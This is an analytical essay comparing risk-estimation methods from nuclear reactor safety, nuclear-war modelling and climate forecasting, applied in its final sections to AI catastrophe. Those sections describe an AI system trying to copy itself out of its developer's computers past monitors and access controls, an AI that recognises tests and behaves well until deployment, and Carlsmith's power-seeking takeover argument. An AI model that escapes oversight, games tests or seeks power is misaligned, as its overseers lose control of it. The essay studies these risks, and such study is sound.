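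The group was certain only that the study's stated uncertainty was much too small. Analysts on the industry's side agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Understating the uncertainty can also understate the risk. The team described most uncertain quantities with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. Suppose the median is one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years and there is a 90% chance that the true rate is within a factor of five of it. The mean is then about 1 in 12,400. If the range is a factor of 30 either way, the median stays the same but the mean rises to about 1 in 2,400. A published median would not show that the mean was higher,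 or that years of safe operation would bring it down by ruling out some of the highest rates.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it still let its staff use the method to compare accident sequences, provided the data were good enough.

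### Predictions and the record through Fukushima

By the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns was 0.7. The best-known accidents had melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. Five is about seven times the expected number, but the three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so it is fairer to count three accidents.

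If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 3%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, we would expect 3.5 accidents, so three would not be surprising. The comparison is also unfair to Rasmussen's team because they studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two at the predicted rate is more than one in ten. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the reactors the team studied.

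The cause of the Fukushima accident is more informative than the count. A tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves at coastal plants and judged the risk negligible, because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. The tree therefore had no branch for a higher wave, which would be a common cause of many failures.

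### Using the trees to rank weaknesses

Defenders of the method argue that it is mainly useful for finding a plant's weakest parts, even if the total is unreliable. Rasmussen's team found that in one of the two reactors it studied, the largest releases of radioactive material would most often start with a pair of valves between high-pressure and low-pressure pipes. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the other then broke, water would escape outside the containment building. The NRC put the chance of this accident at about 4 in a million per reactor-year and calculated that monthly tests of the valves would make it about 20 times smaller. The tests were worth doing whether the total risk of a meltdown was 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 100,000. By 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues, the plants with this problem had already dealt with it.

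The trees also changed which accidents took priority. The team estimated that small pipe breaks were ten times as common as large ones and led to about seven times as many meltdowns, even though small breaks seem less dangerous. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC had not shifted its research and regulation enough towards small leaks and human error. Six months later, a small leak and mistakes by operators led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, recounts in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* how the accident restored support for a method that the commission had disowned two months earlier. The NRC now uses the method alongside engineering judgement in much of its regulation.

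This is good evidence for the defence, but a ranking can also be wrong. The order of single failures doesn't change if every failure rate is ten times too low, but it can change if only one of them is. After Browns Ferry, the team put the risk of a meltdown caused by fire at about a fifth of the risk from all other causes, so if that estimate was ten times too low, fire would be the largest danger. Lewis and colleagues weren't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team believed. A ranking is most reliable among similar failures with similar data, such as two ways of arranging the same pumps.

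### Inadvertent nuclear war

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its totals because it knew of no comprehensive way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack. This is a much bigger problem for analysts of nuclear war, since a war requires somebody to decide to launch. The case most like a reactor accident is inadvertent war, in which a warning system gives a false alarm and leaders launch because they believe they are under attack.

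In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) treated false alarms as random events with an average yearly rate, and used a fault tree to map how an alarm might lead to a launch. Their inputs included the chance of a crisis between the two countries and the chance that leaders would respond to a false alarm by launching missiles. Their estimates of the yearly risk varied by more than a factor of 100.

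A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why the range is so wide:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × share that occur in a crisis × chance of a launch in response

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each of three ranges: there are 0.05 to 0.5 serious alarms a year, 1% to 10% of them occur in a crisis, and 1% to 10% of those would lead to a launch. Each range spans a factor of ten. Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 200,000 a year, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 200, a thousandfold range. If the uncertainties are independent and log-normal, the 90% range for the product is only about 54-fold, from roughly 1 in 46,000 to 1 in 860 a year, because the analyst is unlikely to be far off in the same direction on all three.

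The steps may not be independent, however. A crisis puts forces on alert, which can produce more suspicious signals, and also makes leaders more willing to believe them. This makes the crisis a common cause, like the flood that disables both pumps. In the middle of the example's range, about 3% of serious alarms occur in a crisis. If the real share were 50%, the risk would be about 16 times as high, even with the same number of alarms.

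The last step is the hardest to estimate. Warning systems have produced enough false alarms for analysts to count, but no leader has ever launched nuclear weapons because of one. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. Nobody knows how likely his superiors would have been to retaliate if he had reported an attack. Suppose there had been five equally serious alarms and no launch. Even if the chance of a launch were 45% each time, all five alarms would pass without one about one time in twenty, so analysts couldn't use that record to tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance.

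### Other routes to nuclear war

False alarms are only one way a nuclear war could start. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios. In some, a state deliberately strikes first. In others, a conventional war or a crisis escalates, or leaders mistake a false alarm or a terrorist's nuclear explosion for an attack by another state. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but doesn't calculate a total probability.

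A list like this shows which route an estimate covers. A figure for false alarms between the United States and Russia leaves out a war between India and Pakistan, and a treaty that improved warning systems would do little to prevent a deliberate attack. But the routes overlap. If leaders misread a false alarm during a conventional war, an analyst could count the result under either heading but not both, so Kaplan and Garrick require the categories in a set of triplets to be mutually exclusive.

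The consequences of a nuclear war vary even more than those of a meltdown, since a war could involve one weapon or thousands. A single "probability of nuclear war" counts both as the same event, while a curve of frequency against deaths would show the difference. To draw that curve, analysts would need to estimate how often a nuclear war stops after the first few explosions, which nobody has observed.

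In 2023 the US National Academies published a report for Congress, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*. Its committee reviewed methods for analysing these risks but did not estimate a probability. It considered structured analysis useful for decisions, while stressing that there is little direct evidence and that much depends on the beliefs and choices of leaders and their opponents. The NRC took a similar position in 1979, although reactor analysts can at least test components such as pumps.

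### What the method needs

A tree gives a reliable total only if it includes every important initiating event. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that analysts can't prove a tree is complete and can only try to show that they have left out little. Some omissions are deliberate. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, assessments of American plants assumed that ageing did no damage and that the steel vessel around the fuel couldn't fail, even though a brittle vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close.

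Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category called "other" for everything the analyst hasn't thought of. They estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and the evidence here is that no such accident has happened yet. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted causes produce a meltdown once in 100 reactor-years and once in 10,000. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown when Rasmussen's team finished its study. That record lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 12%, but the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is still about once in 780 reactor-years, or 26 times the team's total for all the causes it listed.

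This example starts from pessimistic assumptions, but it shows how much experience it takes to rule out unknown dangers. After thousands of reactor-years with no meltdown from an unlisted cause, the higher rate would be almost impossible. For nuclear war, experience accumulates one year at a time. With the same two rates, eighty years without a nuclear war would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 31%.

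Kaplan and Garrick add that an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to reject nuclear power, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. This is a fair reply to someone choosing between power stations if the gaps are similar in size, but it doesn't make either total more accurate.

The method also needs data for the branches. Even for reactors, Rasmussen's team gave most failure rates a range spanning a factor of 10 to 100, and the records came largely from equipment that had never been through a nuclear accident. Engineers can narrow such a range by running a pump in hot steam. Military exercises can test how quickly officers pass on a warning, but they can't show what a president would do after concluding that missiles were half an hour away.

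Finally, analysts need to know how much one failure raises the probability of another. Engineers can check a plant's drawings for a shared generator, or move one of two pumps out of a room that might flood. For nuclear war, the links between a crisis, a false alarm and a decision to launch depend on the judgement of a few people in two or more governments, who may change their plans after reading the analysis.

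## How climate scientists split up future warming

Global warming is a matter of degree, with no single moment of failure like a reactor meltdown. How far it goes depends on the choices of billions of people as well as on physics. Climate scientists therefore study each step from emissions to damage separately. People emit carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases. Oceans and plants absorb roughly half of the CO2, and the rest raises its concentration in the air. The higher concentration warms the planet, and the warming causes damage such as floods and failed harvests.

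Each link has its own experts and evidence. Physicists can estimate how much a given amount of CO2 warms the Earth without forecasting the price of coal. Estimates for different links can also move in opposite directions. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that researchers have lowered their highest emissions scenario, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, now expects more harm from any given amount of warming. Someone who followed only a "probability of climate catastrophe" might see little change and miss both developments.

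The middle links can be estimated together, because warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted. *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025) uses the IPCC's estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.18 °C. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) includes a scenario in which climate policies stay as they were in 2025, with 2,814 billion tonnes of emissions from 2024 to 2100. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 °C of further warming, with about two chances in three that it falls between 0.8 and 1.8 °C. Even if we knew future emissions exactly, we would still be quite unsure about the temperature.

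### The Kaya identity and the forecasts built on it

To forecast emissions, researchers usually start from an equation that the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya proposed:

CO2 emissions = population × (income / population) × (energy / income) × (CO2 / energy)

Income here means gross domestic product (GDP). The equation must be true, because everything on the right cancels except CO2. Today, roughly 8 billion people earn about $20,000 each a year, use about 1.1 kilowatt-hours of energy per dollar and emit about 0.21 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying these gives 37 billion tonnes of CO2 a year.

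Splitting emissions this way shows why progress on one factor may not lower the total. Jiang and colleagues multiply the last two factors to get carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per dollar of GDP. Between 2015 and 2024 the world cut carbon intensity by 25%, more than the 20% that past trends implied. But world GDP grew by 41%, and 1.41 × 0.75 is about 1.06, so emissions rose by about 6%.

The Kaya identity is true by definition, so it can't show how its factors affect one another, as *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* points out. For example, a tax that makes energy cleaner might also slow income growth. Forecasters have to estimate such links from data.

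In *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017) turned the identity into a probabilistic forecast. They took the United Nations' probabilistic population forecasts and fitted statistical models of income and carbon intensity to data from 1960 to 2010 for about 150 countries. They then simulated many possible futures, multiplied the three factors in each, and converted total emissions into warming. The median forecast for 2100 was 3.2 °C above nineteenth-century temperatures, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C. The chance of staying below 2 °C, the main goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement, was 5%.

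Raftery and colleagues worked out how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty about emissions in 2100. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, so the variance can be divided among them. Income per person accounted for 50%, carbon intensity for 48% and population for only 2%. Most population growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa, which they expected to produce only about 6% of the world's emissions in 2100, even with nearly four times as many people. A better population forecast would therefore do little to improve the emissions forecast.

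They tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1980 and forecasting the next thirty years. Actual emissions stayed inside the 90% range, even during China's boom after 2000. No forecast of an AI catastrophe has been tested as much, but thirty years is much shorter than the ninety the 2017 forecast covers. The forecast also assumes that the trends of the past fifty years broadly continue, and it leaves out new kinds of climate law and any sudden switch to cheap clean energy.

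In *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80% beyond nationally determined contributions*, Liu and Raftery (2021) updated the data to 2015 and again found a 5% chance of staying below 2 °C. Jiang and colleagues then added nine more years of data and revised the method. They also ran the new method on the old data to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Forecast | Income and emissions data up to | Median warming by 2100 | Chance below 2 °C | Chance above 3 °C |
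|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raftery and colleagues | 2010 | 3.2 °C | 5% | – |
| Liu and Raftery | 2015 | – | 5% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, new method on old data | 2015 | 2.6 °C | 18% | 26% |
| Jiang and colleagues, new method on new data | 2024 | 2.4 °C | 17% | 9% |

The published chance of staying below 2 °C rose from 5% in 2021 to 17% in 2025, but the whole increase came from a revised method, which uses a lower estimate of how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The nine years of new data slightly lowered that chance, so the increase can't be credited to the Paris Agreement. The same data cut the chance of exceeding 3 °C by about two-thirds, although the median forecast fell by only 0.2 °C. The same evidence can therefore change the probabilities of moderate and extreme warming by very different amounts.

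The assumptions matter as much here as they do for AI. Jiang and colleagues forecast warming if current trends continue, including the recent faster fall in carbon intensity. Hausfather's frozen-policy scenario gives a median of 2.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C, so the chance of staying below 2 °C is less than 5%. A journalist could describe either forecast as what happens if the world carries on as it is.

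### Natural variability, models and scenarios

Planners want to know why a climate forecast is uncertain, because research will reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divided this uncertainty among three sources. Natural variability is the climate's own fluctuation, which can hide or reverse a warming trend for a decade. Model uncertainty exists because climate models give different amounts of warming for the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing what people will emit.

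They used 15 climate models, each run with high, medium and low emissions, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 temperature forecasts. The average variance of the wiggles around the curves measures natural variability, V. The variance between models within a scenario, averaged over the three scenarios, measures model uncertainty, M. The variance between the average curves for the three scenarios measures scenario uncertainty, S. For a forecast t years ahead,

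total variance = V + M(t) + S(t)

V does not depend on t because Hawkins and Sutton assumed that natural variability stays the same size. M and S grow as the curves spread apart, so each source's share of the total variance changes with time. For average temperatures over the next decade, natural variability accounted for 40–60% of the variance in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere, and its share exceeded 70% near the poles. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest source over much of the globe, though model uncertainty was still the largest near the poles.

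Scenario uncertainty contributes very little to the uncertainty in warming forecasts for about the first thirty years, because the climate takes decades to respond to a change in emissions. Two people who disagree about climate policy should therefore give similar forecasts for 2040, even if their forecasts for 2100 differ greatly. If they disagree about 2040, they should compare their climate models.

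The shares also depend on what people are forecasting. In *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change* (2011), Hawkins and Sutton found that natural variability plays a larger part for rainfall than for temperature. Better climate models would therefore help a farmer less in predicting the next decade's rainfall than in predicting its temperature.

The sources of uncertainty interact, although the formula assumes they don't. Suppose two models forecast 1 °C and 2 °C of warming with low emissions, and 3 °C and 6 °C with high emissions. The gap between the models is three times as wide with high emissions, so the variance between them is nine times as large (2.25 against 0.25). Averaging gives M = 1.25 and S = 2.25, which add up to the correct total of 3.5. But M now includes 0.25 that arises only because the more sensitive model reacts more strongly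 to high emissions. The average also hides the fact that choosing the better model matters far more if emissions are high.

S also depends on which scenarios are chosen. Hawkins and Sutton weighted their three scenarios equally, which treats them as equally likely, although nobody had said they were. According to Hausfather, the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment range from 1.6 to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C for the previous set. If we measured S from the highest and lowest scenarios alone, this change would reduce it by about 72%.

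Later generations of models changed the other two shares. Researchers can now run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which measures natural variability directly. Several models in the previous generation, CMIP6, warmed much more than the rest and increased the spread between models. The IPCC reduced their influence by also using evidence from observed warming. In the new generation, CMIP7, most models will calculate how much CO2 stays in the air. Earlier projects gave every model the same concentrations, which left out the uncertainty in that calculation, so the change will probably increase model uncertainty.

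The spread between models can also be smaller than their likely error. Fifteen models could agree closely and all be wrong, since many of them share code and assumptions. The working paper *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation* argues that existing methods understate uncertainty because they explore too few of the ways a model could be wrong. Hawkins and Sutton also thought their estimates were probably lower limits.

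### Combining evidence on climate sensitivity

Much of the disagreement between models comes from differences in climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from doubling the CO2 in the air. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2013, after 34 more years of research, the IPCC gave the same range and added that there was at least a 66% chance that the true value was inside it.

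Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining three kinds of evidence: the warming since the nineteenth century, the Earth's temperature in the distant past (including the most recent ice age), and physical knowledge of how clouds, water vapour and ice amplify or reduce warming. They used Bayes' theorem to find which values of sensitivity fit all three. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, less than half as wide as the old one, and their 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C.

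Combining evidence in this way works well only if the lines are largely independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that sensitivity is dangerously high. They then see three lines of evidence, each half as likely to appear if sensitivity is high as if it isn't. If the three are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 32, a probability of 3%. If all three rest on the same measurement, they count as one line of evidence, and the probability falls only to 11%.

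Sherwood and colleagues worried that one error in the climate models could distort all three lines of evidence, because they used the models to help interpret each one. They looked for uncertainties that affected more than one line, allowed for them, and considered what would follow if a whole line were worthless. They also varied their starting assumptions. Across their robustness tests, the 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5 °C. The widest 90% range was 2.0 to 5.7 °C, with an upper limit 1 °C higher and a lower limit 0.3 °C lower than in their main estimate.

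The evidence is also stronger against low values than against high ones. A sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, whereas the best evidence against a value above 4.5 °C comes mainly from how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age. People who worry about catastrophe care most about high values, where there is less evidence.

### Likelihood and confidence

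The IPCC has a separate vocabulary for how probable something is and for how well scientists understand it. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and doesn't use numbers. IPCC authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. In 2021 they judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. New research is therefore more likely to move the upper limit.

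Confidence describes how easily new evidence could change a probability, so even a high probability can be held with low confidence. Most p(doom)s omit this information. Readers would learn more about Hubinger's estimate from "10%, with low confidence" than from "more than 10%".

The terms work only if everyone uses them the same way. Raftery and colleagues called their 90% range of warming the "likely range". A reader who knew the IPCC scale could take that to mean up to a one-in-three chance of warming outside the range, when the forecast chance was one in ten. Jiang and colleagues corrected this in 2025 by calling their 90% range "very likely".

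### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it used them to project 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that officials couldn't tell from this range whether 5.8 °C was a serious danger or a remote possibility. He thought officials would end up guessing the probabilities themselves, and that the experts who had built the scenarios would guess better.

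Two of those experts, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that the probabilities natural scientists use don't suit social questions. Nobody can measure how often a society chooses coal over solar power, and people can change course after reading a forecast. They described a scenario as an answer to a "what if" question. They feared that attaching probabilities to scenarios would present experts' opinions as knowledge and hide how uncertain the future is.

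Later events mostly support Schneider. In 2011 researchers published a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. They meant it to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available. But they didn't assign it a probability, and many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual". In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

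In April 2026, scientists designing the next set of scenarios called such high emissions implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. President Trump announced that a UN committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He treated RCP8.5 as a forecast, which it was never meant to be, but others had done the same for years. Some climate advocates made the opposite mistake and credited policy with the whole 1.7 °C difference between RCP8.5 and the path the world is now on. Hausfather and colleagues think real progress accounts for about 0.7 °C. The rest of the difference comes from the fact that RCP8.5 was never the most likely future.

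A probability might have prevented some of this confusion. The 2017 forecast by Raftery and colleagues gave a 90% range of 2,300 to 5,700 billion tonnes for total emissions up to 2100. Emissions in RCP8.5 total 6,840 billion tonnes, well above that range, even though the forecast used no income or emissions data after 2010. Such a forecast does depend on debatable assumptions, as Grübler and Nakicenovic argued, and this one's probabilities later changed a great deal. But readers can see and criticise those assumptions, which is harder when each reader guesses privately.

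Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, still give no probabilities for the seven new scenarios. They argue that probabilistic forecasts of emissions require subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. They say only that every scenario is plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, but warn against treating the medium scenario as the most likely. This is a partial ranking without numbers, and calling a likelihood "not negligible" is still a judgement about probability.

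Their scenarios also assume that climate change does no damage to the economy, so that other researchers can calculate the damage without counting it twice. This assumption makes the high scenario less realistic, because severe warming might reduce economic activity and emissions.

Whether the missing probabilities matter depends on who is using the scenarios. A government choosing a climate policy mainly needs to know what happens under each policy. An engineer designing a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so they need to know how high the water may rise whatever governments do. Hausfather's ranges imply that the chance of more than 4 °C of warming by 2100 is roughly 15% in the high scenario and 4% in the medium one, if the upper half of each range follows a bell curve. If the engineer gives the high scenario a 10% chance and the medium one 90%, the overall risk is about 5%. Giving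 each scenario 50% raises it to 9%. The engineer has to choose some weights, and an expert's would probably be better than their own.

### Storylines, and how warming becomes harm

Sometimes experts can't give useful probabilities for a local disaster. In 2018 the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed describing physically consistent "storylines" instead. A city might take the worst storm in its records and ask what the same storm would do in a world 2 °C warmer. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so scientists can say a good deal about the extra rain without knowing how often such storms will happen. The city can then check whether its drains and hospitals would cope.

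A storyline helps people prepare for an event, but to decide how much to spend on preparing, they also need at least a rough idea of how likely the event is compared with other dangers. The choice of storyline matters too, since a city that studies only storms may overlook drought.

Sherwood and colleagues used storylines differently. They listed what would have to be true, given all the evidence, for climate sensitivity to be very high or very low. For it to be very high, for example, scientists would have to be wrong about what ice-age temperatures imply. These lists work much like fault trees. Readers who distrust the calculated probabilities can judge for themselves how believable each list is.

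For the last link, from warming to harm, the IPCC treats risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the dangerous event, such as a cyclone. Exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 a cyclone of comparable strength killed about 4,000. Exposure had grown, since the population had roughly doubled, but warnings and storm shelters had made people far less vulnerable.

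### Which methods suit which parts of AI risk

Climate scientists break down the amount of future warming, which can take any value, and the uncertainty about it, whereas reactor analysts break down one definite failure into the paths that lead to it. AI risk includes problems of both kinds.

Trees suit a specific accident with known safeguards. Suppose an AI system tries to copy itself out of its developer's computers. An analyst can draw branches for whether monitoring catches the attempt, whether access controls block it, and whether staff shut the system down in time. The analyst can also test each safeguard and look for common causes of failure, such as a monitor that runs on the same model it is watching.

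Climate methods are better suited to trends that build up gradually, such as the growth of AI capabilities. An analyst could write an equation like the Kaya identity in which effective computing power is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective computing power grows twelvefold. As with the Kaya identity, the weakness is that the factors affect one another. AI systems that improve software would raise efficiency faster as they became more capable.

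The split between natural variability, models and scenarios is harder to apply to a yes-or-no catastrophe, because a 10% chance has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 whatever the reasons for the doubt. The split works better for a quantity that affects the risk, such as the year AGI arrives. Forecasters could ask how much of their uncertainty about that year comes from government policy and how much from not knowing which technical approach will work. LEAP's researchers have so far split the variation in their panel's forecasts into disagreement among experts and each expert's own doubt, but have not split it by cause.

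Scenarios are useful for collective choices about AI, such as whether to slow it down, and LEAP already uses slow and rapid scenarios. The dispute over RCP8.5 suggests that researchers should publish a probability with each scenario, or at least say which one they consider extreme. Otherwise, people may mistake a forecast that assumes rapid progress for the overall forecast.

The risk from AI misuse can be split into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If a model makes it easier to find flaws in software, the hazard is the attacks that follow, exposure is the number of hospitals and power stations using that software, and vulnerability depends on how quickly they can repair it or switch to backups. Two people might agree about the model's abilities but disagree about the expected deaths because one of them thinks hospitals are better prepared.

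Researchers could judge how hard it is to align superintelligence by combining experiments on current models, theoretical arguments, and experience with controlling other complex systems, as Sherwood and colleagues combined lines of evidence on climate sensitivity. But climate scientists can check their estimates against more than a century of measured warming, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. The three kinds of evidence on alignment may also share an assumption, for example that more capable systems will behave like current ones.

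A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, so a safeguard that held in every trial could still fail in use. Reactor analysts and climate scientists haven't had to allow for this, since pumps and the atmosphere don't behave differently because somebody is testing them.

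## Chains and trees of premises for AI catastrophe

Reactor analysts multiply the chance of a broken pipe by the chance that each safeguard then fails. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover in much the same way. He divided it into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

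The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
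| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

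The numbers were his own judgements, and he explained his doubts about each step. Companies might get what they need from collections of specialised systems that don't plan strategically. Ordinary testing might expose most dangerous systems before release. Smaller failures might prompt governments to act before any failure cost $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even damage on that scale would fall far short of the loss of all human power.

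Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and came to about 40% when he used high-end figures for the premises. He also thought 5% was a minimum, since an AI catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note gave no new figures for the premises, so readers couldn't tell which of them had changed. Both totals predate the release of ChatGPT, and neither is a current estimate.

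### Replacing one number in the chain

A reader who disagrees with one figure can change it and keep the rest. Someone who thinks the AI systems of 2026 have confirmed the first two premises can set both to 100%. The overall probability is then the product of the other four, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

That 10% is calculated from Carlsmith's old figures and is not his view. It also leaves the probabilities of the later premises unchanged, although they may depend on when the systems arrive. When he put the third premise at 40%, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrived in 2026, researchers had only five of those years. Raising the third premise to 60% for that reason would bring the total to 15%.

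### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers' own totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were 2% or lower. The table shows six of the reviewers beside Carlsmith. They include the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies the risks and governance of AI. The last row comes from superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment recruited to assess the same premises. Carlsmith published their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

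| | Feasible | Incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
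| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Thorstad wanted a better argument that capable systems would seek power, and doubted that people would lose control permanently. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected APS systems by about 2030 and an inadequate response to early failures. His six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He worried that multiplying many stages gives misleading results, and he also gave some weight to the views of other pessimists.

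Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimated 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer expected them and thought people would catch failures early. If both learned that the systems had arrived and kept their other figures, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to 2.5%.

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, and Carlsmith's to 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. The superforecasters and Carlsmith therefore disagreed mostly about whether failures would grow into a catastrophe, rather than whether people would build powerful systems that are hard to make safe. The superforecasters also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this largely an ethical question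 and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

The superforecasters' median total was 1%, five times the 0.2% you get by multiplying their median answers together. The medians in LEAP's survey were inconsistent in a similar way. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions this long-term.

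### When one failure is enough

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose total was the highest of the twelve, also objected to the structure of the argument. In Carlsmith's chain, six things have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the situation is closer to one in which several things have to go right for humanity to survive, and a single failure may be enough to kill everyone.

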